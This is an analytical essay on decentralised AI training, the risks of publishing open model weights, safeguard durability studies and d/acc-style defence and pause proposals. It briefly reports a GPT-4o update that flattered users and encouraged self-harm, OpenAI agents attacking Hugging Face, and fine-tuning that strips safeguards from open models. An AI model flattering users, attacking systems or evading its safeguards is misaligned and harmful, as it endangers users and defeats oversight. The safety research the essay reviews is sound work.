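
Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with earlier models trained over the internet and with Llama 2, which Meta had trained in a data centre. A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (× 10^23) | MMLU score |
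|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 | 65.6% |

Consilience shows that size alone is a poor measure of a training run's success. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called it the largest distributed training run ever, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on MMLU. Nous Research has since moved on to training several other models.

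Covenant-72B is a much stronger result. It beat Llama 2 on MMLU with a little over half the compute, though it did worse on several tests of common sense. Differences in training data may partly explain both results. But Llama 2 was by then more than two and a half years old. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

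Another company, 0G Labs (2026), disputes the record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it announced that it was retraining the model in public and would release the weights when it finished. Lidin and colleagues had already released their model's weights, so outsiders could check their claims more easily.

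### Could internet training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while compute for frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

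Epoch AI doubts that the networks will obtain enough chips to catch up this decade. It compares them with two earlier projects that used many people's computers:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated the movement of proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.
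- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a frontier model in late 2025.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The lower figure looks too high, because the largest active network it found, Templar, already ran at 9 × 10^17 operations a second and would grow less than threefold if it matched Folding@home's peak. The Bitcoin comparison shows how much equipment people will buy if they expect a profit, but a network training AI would first need a comparable source of income. Even $30 billion is about 4% of what the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026.

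Better algorithms will let small groups train more capable models with the same chips. Buterin expects that within four years, today's data centres will be able to do what larger ones could do in two, according to Frances (2026), writing for the cryptocurrency site Coinspeaker. The leading companies can use better algorithms too, so this helps small groups match earlier leading models more than it helps them match the current ones.

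Large companies can also use methods like DiLoCo. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by a community from training by one company across several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Spreading out the training could help a company that cannot get enough electricity in one place, but the company would still fully control the model.

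Internet training already matters to regulators, though, because rules that inspectors enforce by watching large data centres would miss a model like Covenant-72B. The models these rules miss will become more capable as the networks grow.

### Running a model is much easier

A network can run a model without solving most of these problems. It can send one person's question to a computer in Brazil and another's to one in Norway, and the two computers don't have to exchange anything. Each needs only enough memory for the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes. Compressing it to four bits per parameter reduces that to 36 gigabytes, which fits on some desktop computers. Even with the same compression, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes.

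Some later stages of training also resemble running a model. To improve a model's reasoning, developers often have it attempt many problems, score the answers and adjust the weights to favour the better ones. Different computers can produce the answers separately. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers to do this, and producing the answers took about four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. But INTELLECT-2 started from a model that Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had already trained.

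### What have blockchain networks delivered?

Strangers who pool their computer chips need a way to divide the rewards and catch cheats. Some AI networks pay contributors in digital tokens using a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. On Bittensor, the best-known of these networks, "miners" do AI work and "validators" grade it.

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that powerful AI can be built outside a few large companies. Anyone with suitable equipment could join or leave during training. A validator tested whether each contributor's changes improved the model on a small sample of text, and only changes from the highest-scoring contributors went into the model. Contributors received a negative score if their changes helped more with random text than with the text assigned to them, because this suggested copying. The system also limited the size of each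 contribution so that no participant could dominate the result.

The project relied heavily on a few suppliers. Each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which cost far more than most households could afford. Clark put the number of contributors at about 20. They exchanged their changes through storage run by the American company Cloudflare. The Opentensor Foundation controls Bittensor's own ledger, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*. Li and colleagues, who want blockchains to counterbalance large AI companies, acknowledge that using one does not guarantee decentralisation.

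Paying in tokens can also make the supply of chips less reliable. Frances found that seven of the largest AI tokens lost an average of 29.7% of their value in the month to early November 2026. When prices fall, contributors earn less and may take their chips elsewhere. Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule because fewer contributors took part than planned, though they do not blame token prices.

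Blockchain networks may have done better at running models. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reported in January 2026 that Chutes, a service on Bittensor, had become the leading provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects users with companies running models. The claim comes from Grayscale, an asset manager that has applied to sell a fund based on Bittensor's token, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Even if it is true, a service that runs published models depends on someone else to train them.

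Governments could pay for that training. Li and colleagues recommend that governments fund open models as a public alternative to those of private companies. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a model with about a trillion parameters, using shared public computers in the European Union. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so needs less computing than its size suggests. Such a project does not have to win customers from the large companies or persuade strangers to contribute chips, but the government would have to keep paying, because a model trained once would soon fall behind.

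## Should the weights of the most capable models be published?

Most groups outside the large companies start from weights that others have published, so how widely AI spreads depends heavily on what developers are willing to release.

### What does publication change?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five effects of publishing a model's weights. More people can get the model, they can adapt it more freely, and they can run it on their own computers. The developer can no longer withdraw it and usually cannot see what people do with it.

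In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people came to download more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). If someone found a serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a better model, but it could not make anybody stop using the old one.

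Safeguards are also much weaker after publication. A company that runs a closed model can screen questions and answers and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Someone with their own copy has no account to close, doesn't have to keep the filters, and can alter the model itself. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough alteration can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult and expensive.

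Closed models can be dangerous too, because people find ways to trick them and thieves may steal their weights. The case against publishing weights therefore depends on how much danger publishing adds.

### How much danger does a published model add?

A model that explains how viruses spread adds little danger if a library book explains it just as well. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend estimating marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what people could do without it. The table shows their six-step framework applied to a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus.

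| Step | What to establish | In the case of biology |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what, and with which resources | Someone with little laboratory experience follows a model's guidance |
| Existing risk | How great the danger is without open models | Much of the information is already on the internet, and trained biologists may not need AI |
| Existing defences | What already stands in the way | Laboratory work is hard, and laws control dangerous pathogens |
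| Marginal risk | What open models add | Compare people who use a model with people who have only the internet |
| New defences | How easily society can counter the added risk | Developers keep hazardous text out of training, or DNA suppliers check orders more strictly |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Later models may help more, and users may become more skilled |

In 2024 the evidence for the fourth step was thin. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. In two experiments, language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. But finding information may not be the main obstacle, and these experiments could not show whether a model would help someone carry out an attack.

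The framework does not always support publication. Kapoor and colleagues judged that fake sexual images of real people posed a considerable marginal risk, because open image models had made them much easier to produce and had already harmed people. Casper and colleagues report that altered open models have since become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material.

One weakness of the method is that the baseline moves. If a developer compares each new model with the last one published, the added risk may look small every time, but ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would multiply it by 2.6. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying the model. It recommends evaluating models again after release, and testing open models most intensively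 when they are more capable than the best closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh risks against benefits.

### Does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

The best evidence on the biological case comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The others could use the internet but not AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came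 from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

AI seems to have helped somewhat with the intermediate work. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had chosen in advance.

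The companies had switched off the separate safety filters they normally run alongside these models. This makes the trial more relevant to publication, because participants had some of the freedom that people with their own copy would have. The trial is fairly good evidence that publishing models of that generation would not have let many beginners produce viruses.

The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and better models may not make these errors. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the trial did not test whether models help experienced biologists. However, the researchers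 provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Can safeguards survive alteration?

Teaching a finished model to refuse dangerous questions does not remove its knowledge, so researchers have tried to prevent models from learning the dangerous material at all.

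O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter first searched every document for suspicious terms from a list, and more than 90% passed. A small AI model then checked the rest for hazardous biology. This filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. In a stricter version, they skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

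The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology and did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. Attempts to restore that knowledge failed through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not much for someone who already has the equipment and skill. Obtaining suitable text might be a bigger obstacle, since even the fairly harmless research material they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to assemble. Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous information it finds through a search tool. It works badly against general behaviour such as abusive language, which a model can learn from almost anywhere.

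Results since then have been mixed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they adjusted the weights once to make the model worse at predicting the documents they didn't want it to learn. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured how much medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

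| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The benefit grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the models that cause most concern are much larger. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the largest model in the table, so the safeguard still took little training to undo. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject they were meant to keep. A trillion-parameter model would be about a thousand times larger than any that Glarou and Jaggi tested, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

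The results for specialised models are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. This reduced the models' abilities with viruses and left their other abilities largely intact, but someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data could overcome the safeguard.

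Before release, developers can also test how dangerous a hostile user could make a model. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025 and concluded that the model would add little to the biological capabilities of existing open models. This was a judgement about marginal risk, so it applies only to that model at that time.

### What do people gain from published weights?

Outside researchers benefit most clearly from published weights. Companies regularly retire closed models, so experiments on them can't be repeated, whereas a published model stays the same for as long as anyone keeps a copy. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Of the research papers that used a single family of models in 2026, 44% used open models, according to a study cited in NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*.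 To find out where a model's biases come from, however, researchers also need its training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep secret.

Another advantage of published weights is privacy, because a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. The hospital then decides who sees the records, though they are only as safe as its own security.

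Published models can also be much cheaper. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Other companies may save less. NDTV reports that large companies' use of open models has fallen, because many will pay extra for support and the best performance. But in a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open models.

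Open weights also make people less dependent on a supplier. An executive at another software company told Cybernews that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to closed ones capable enough. Canada's 2026 AI strategy promotes open-source AI partly as an alternative to depending on a few proprietary systems, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

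Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute sees preventing a concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Published weights let people other than the developer decide how a model should behave, but they do not reduce the advantage of whoever has the most chips.

Only some of these benefits require the most capable model. Revolut saves money if a cheaper model is good enough for its engineers, and a hospital can summarise records privately with a year-old model. But research on new dangers, defence against the latest attacks and protection from a powerful developer all depend on having a model close to the frontier, and those models would also do the most damage if misused.

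### What have governments and developers decided?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to gather evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, encouraged developers to publish models. NDTV reports that the White House's 2026 framework for reviewing advanced models before release covers only the most powerful closed systems. If so, it leaves out open models, for which review before release matters most because they can't be withdrawn afterwards, as closed models can.

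The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable open models more strictly than other open models. Developers of free, open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

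Llama 2 used only about a twelfth of the limit. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the limit. European law does not forbid publishing such a model, but some of the duties are hard to meet once a model is published. A developer cannot easily track incidents involving copies it cannot see, so it has to rely mostly on testing before release.

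Meta has changed course twice in 2026. After publishing several generations of Llama, it launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April. On 10 August it published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release Spark's too. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an accompanying essay that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself a danger. People who had built on Llama could keep their copies, but for four months they had no assurance of an open successor.

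Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The Chinese government may not let these companies publish their weights indefinitely. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that in July Xi Jinping called for both openness and AI that remains secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

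Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published in August 2026, has become the main test case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though it acknowledged that defenders can use the model too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to want independent tests. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often do not know which tools an attacker used.

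An American ban on publication would not remove GLM-5.3 or stop Chinese companies from releasing its successors. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since one willing publisher is enough to make such models available. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models. These would give honest users a better choice, but an attacker could still pick the model with the weakest safeguards. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes the libertarian case that restrictions would harm innovation and liberty more than open models harm security.

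Delaying publication is less drastic. Casper and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish the weights. Waiting keeps that choice open, since publication cannot be undone. It also reduces the marginal risk, because other developers may release similar models in the meantime. Open models are only about four months behind the closed frontier, so a short wait would often be long enough for this to happen, and most users would lose little. Delay is therefore sensible for a model well ahead of anything already published, but much harder to justify for one that matches what people can already download.

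### Do audits suit only large closed developers?

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators drew objections from companies that build or share smaller models. In *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, Huang and Isaac report that Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote that a few leading companies could not make AI safe by working in private. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere accused the leading companies of wanting to set the rules for everyone else. Whether audits designed for OpenAI or Anthropic would work for a small developer does not depend on the leading companies' motives.

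Audits that work for large companies might not work for published models, and cost is one reason. Suppose an audit costs $500,000. That is 0.05% of the budget for a company that spends $1 billion on training a model, but five times the budget of a startup that spends $100,000 on adapting a published model to read insurance claims. An evaluator inside a large company can also follow one model from training to use, while a published model may have thousands of altered versions in different countries. Auditing all of them would be impossible, and most would present no unusual danger.

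But exempting every small model would be a mistake. Maiwald and colleagues warn that misuse of specialised biological models could help someone design dangerous new pathogens. Such models are cheap to train and easy to share, and developers typically publish their weights. The largest one they trained had 3 billion parameters and used roughly 6 × 10^21 operations, about 1,800 times less than the European limit. It would probably not count as a general-purpose model under the AI Act. A rule based on compute would miss it, and so would a rule that only compared open models with the best chatbots.

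A better rule would consider what a model can do and what data its developer trained it on. A company that adapts a model to read insurance claims could avoid an audit by declaring that it had added no hazardous data. A laboratory that trains a small model on data about dangerous viruses would need an independent check before publishing it, however little the laboratory spent. The developer of a large open model would test the original thoroughly, including what others might adapt it to do, so that thousands of startups would not have to repeat the work. Europe already divides some of the responsibility this way. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts a general-purpose model normally takes on its developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold exempts nearly all small businesses, but a dangerous adaptation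 can need far less compute, so regulators would also have to ask what data was used.

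## Can defence be sped up instead of slowing everything down?

Rules on publishing model weights may only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, so it makes sense to strengthen likely targets against attack. Some writers go further and reject the choice between speeding up and slowing down, because developers can build protective technologies before riskier ones.

### The order in which technologies arrive

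Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He recommended holding back the most dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, from defensive ones, such as vaccines, which limit the harm it does. They also included substitutes that bring the same benefit at less risk, such as solar power in place of coal.

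Suppose engineered viruses will become easy to make in ten years, but a way to produce vaccines against them quickly will take twelve years to develop.

| What changes | Viruses easy to make | Fast vaccines ready | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years |
| All research goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| All research goes half as fast | Year 20 | Year 24 | 4 years |
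| Only vaccine research speeds up, by a quarter | Year 10 | Year 9.6 | None |

This example partly supports accelerationists, since doubling the speed of everything halves the dangerous period and slowing everything down lengthens it. But a modest boost to vaccines alone removes the dangerous period. The example leaves out governments, which need a certain number of years to prepare however fast the research goes.

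### What d/acc adds

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) responded to Andreessen's manifesto and agreed with much of it. He thinks delaying technology by even a decade would be extremely harmful, and points to the rise in life expectancy over the past century. But he also thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies maximising profit will not find the best direction on their own.

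The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) connects defence with liberty as well as safety. Where people can easily defend themselves, as in mountainous Switzerland, small communities can govern themselves. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all until the strongest side rules. He also cares who controls the protection, so he does not favour defences like medieval castles, which kept attackers out well but belonged to lords.

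His 2023 essay covered four areas of defence.

| Area | Example | How it protects people | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Solar panels and batteries | Homes keep their power if an attack cuts off the grid | Hackers may reach equipment that is online |
| Biological | Air filters | They remove viruses that nobody has identified yet | They do less against close contact |
| Cyber | Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets written requirements | It rules out whole classes of flaws | The requirements may omit something |
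| Information | Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to social media posts | A note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful | Organised groups can pretend to disagree |

Buterin illustrates how such defences would work together with a fictional pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring gives early warning, pocket devices detect the virus in a single breath, and laboratories can make a vaccine within weeks from free instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. If each infected person would normally infect five others, filtered air cuts this to two, and people who take the precautions infect nobody, then the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Without the filters, the average would be two and the disease would keep spreading. Governments don't have to close anything in this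 scenario, but a great many buildings need filters installed beforehand.

In May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed the related idea of "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

### What Buterin rejects

Some supporters of decentralised AI care little about defence. Buterin thinks they may prevent one particular group from becoming dictators, but will leave a world where attack is easy, with a constant risk of catastrophe and of somebody offering protection and then staying in power permanently. He adds that decentralisation alone does not stop AI from taking power away from humanity.

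Buterin is equally critical of central control for the sake of safety. His extreme example is the "freedom tag" in Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a device everyone would wear that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that the centre is often the source of the danger. He cites Covid, which may have come from government-funded research, and the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that it spread through the air. Scientists still dispute the origin of the virus, but the second example doesn't depend on it and illustrates how a mistaken central authority can misdirect everyone at once.

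Buterin thinks slowing technology in general is unstable as well as harmful, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He concedes that restraint can work for a long time, as it has with limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. His followers may favour delay more than he does. In 2023 he asked them on three platforms whether they would rather see a technology too dangerous for general use monopolised or delayed by ten years. He reports that they overwhelmingly preferred delay, whichever monopolist he named. People who follow a cryptocurrency founder probably distrust monopolies more than most, so the poll is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

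### Making somebody liable

The criticism of Buterin's first essay that he found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They said defences might take decades to build, while AGI could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. His 2025 essay therefore offers two fallback measures, liability and a pause button.

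Buterin chose them because he expects most regulation to go out of date. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had trained a very strong model for a reported $6 million. That figure excludes the company's earlier research and experiments, but it shows how easily a model can fall below a fixed threshold. Buterin also thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own forces from regulation.

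Liability rules make whoever caused damage pay for it. Buterin would start with users, since they decide what to do with a model. He hopes this would favour AI that extends a person's abilities over AI that acts on its own. But a user may not have enough money to cover the damage. If a user with $50,000 takes a 1% risk of causing $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $100,000, but the user's expected loss is only $500. Buterin would therefore also hold liable the companies that develop models or offer them as a service, because they have more to lose.

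More unusually, he suggests that if an AI hijacked equipment to do something catastrophic, the equipment's owner should be liable too. This would give every hospital and data centre a reason to improve its security, but it would also punish victims. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had used its servers to cause a disaster, Hugging Face would have shared liability with OpenAI.

Buterin also suggests that developers who keep control of what they build should face more liability than those who give up control. This would protect open-source developers, but a company could escape liability by publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Because no court could collect damages after human extinction, liability works best against disasters that leave a company able to pay.

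### A pause button inside the chips

If liability turned out to be too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. The mechanism would work like this:

1. Manufacturers build a security chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Every week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, publish digital signatures. These are codes that only the signer can produce but any chip can check.
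3. The hardware runs for another week if it receives all three signatures.
4. If any of the bodies withholds its signature, every machine with the lock stops.

The same signatures work for every machine, so the signers cannot exempt a favoured company or army. Buterin calls this a soft pause, since phones and laptops would keep working. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would win the race and then force China to limit its computers. Buterin prefers the signature requirement because it would bind everyone equally.

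The system would take years to prepare. Suppose the world's stock of compute doubles every year and every new chip carries the lock from now on. Chips without the lock would still provide half of all compute after one year, a tenth after 3.3 years and a hundredth after 6.6. Even a successful pause would leave a lot of compute running. By Epoch AI's estimate of the world's chips in December 2025, a 90% cut would leave the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, more than five times the capacity of Anthropic's site in Indiana. A 99% cut would leave about half that site's capacity.

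Because all three signatures are required to keep the machines running, any one body can stop them by not signing. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any week, through error, sabotage or a political dispute, the chance of an unintended shutdown within a year would be about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce it to roughly 0.02%, but two bodies would then have to agree to pause AI.

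A government that controlled one of the signers could also threaten to switch off the world's data centres to get something else it wanted. Nobody could exempt a machine that had the lock, even a hospital's server, but an army could order machines without one, so inspectors would need access to chip factories. Buterin suggests random inspections, but acknowledges that both his measures have holes and are temporary. He expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer can do today.

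### Slower growth of data centres

Buterin's position has shifted since then. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reports that when Sanders proposed halting construction of large AI data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that preparing to cut compute at a critical moment would be more effective than slowing down immediately. On 8 November 2026 he argued that slower growth was probably good in itself. Five days earlier, voters in ten American states had voted on 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 28 of which proposed bans or moratoriums.

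Frances reports that he gave three reasons and said none of them relied on "doomer arguments". First, better algorithms would soon make up for the missing data centres. Second, he wanted more time to protect the world against cyberattacks and biological risks. Third, he argued that many things besides AI hold science back, so delaying AI by a year would delay science by much less than a year. He thought that even if he was wrong, the mistake would be no worse than many other political mistakes.

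He estimates that today's data centres would fall two years behind larger ones. If AI could prevent every death and medicine had to wait the full two years, about 120 million people would die during the delay. If he is right about science, and medicine waited only six months, the number would be about 30 million, and the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points to be justified. That would be fairly easy to achieve if people used the time to build defences, but building fewer data centres does not make anyone do so.

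The first reason also seems to weaken his pause button, because better algorithms would make up for the chips it switched off. If algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, they offset a 90% cut in computing power in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. A large cut could provide the one or two years he wants, but a slightly slower building programme would provide much less.

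The market may slow data center construction anyway. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, note that shares had already fallen before the election because investors doubted AI would earn enough. In October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus hope developers will turn to useful applications, but a company short of money might just as easily cut its safety research.

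### Buterin and Verdon

In 2026 Buterin debated Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on a podcast run by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's investment firm. The recording, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, covers thermodynamics, open hardware, autonomous agents and whether anyone should slow AI down. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) describes it as a debate about whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress and how open source affects who benefits.

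Neither man wants a monopoly, and Buterin is not against AGI. Coinlive reports that he would feel safer if it arrived in eight years instead of four. He thought a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable, and he doubted whether humanity could choose the slower path. He said that computing power alone does not produce progress that takes account of individual people. He gave the example of a city where some residents create advanced technology while others are homeless, which he called "extremely imbalanced acceleration".

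On Bostrom's figures, a four-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by up to 2.9 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. All of them would die before a 400-year delay ended, so it raises quite different moral questions.

*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* reports that Verdon trusts competition to spread power and doubts that decentralised safeguards would work, though it paraphrases him rather than quoting him. A vote among a blockchain's users can take weeks, and rich companies can buy the tokens that carry votes. These are good objections to using blockchains to govern AI, but they don't apply to air filters or secure software. Verdon's own position is weaker on hardware, because competition has so far left most advanced AI chips with one supplier.

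Whether competition spreads power depends partly on how AI improves. Buterin explained this to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. If every developer's AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the leader's relative advantage stays the same. If growth itself speeds up as AI becomes more capable, the advantage widens. Suppose that each AI's yearly growth rate equals its current capability, so one that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. An AI that starts at x₀ then reaches

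x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

after t years. A developer that starts 10% ahead pulls away like this:

| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

The formula soon gives infinite capability, so real growth would have to slow eventually, perhaps because experiments take time or chips run out. Followers can also copy the leader. But if AI research speeds itself up even roughly like this for a while, Verdon cannot count on competition to keep power spread out.

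### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reach some of Buterin's conclusions from a very different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect people to keep control of AI much as they do with other technologies. They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to restrictions on who may have AI. They think restrictions are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few companies whose failures would affect everyone.

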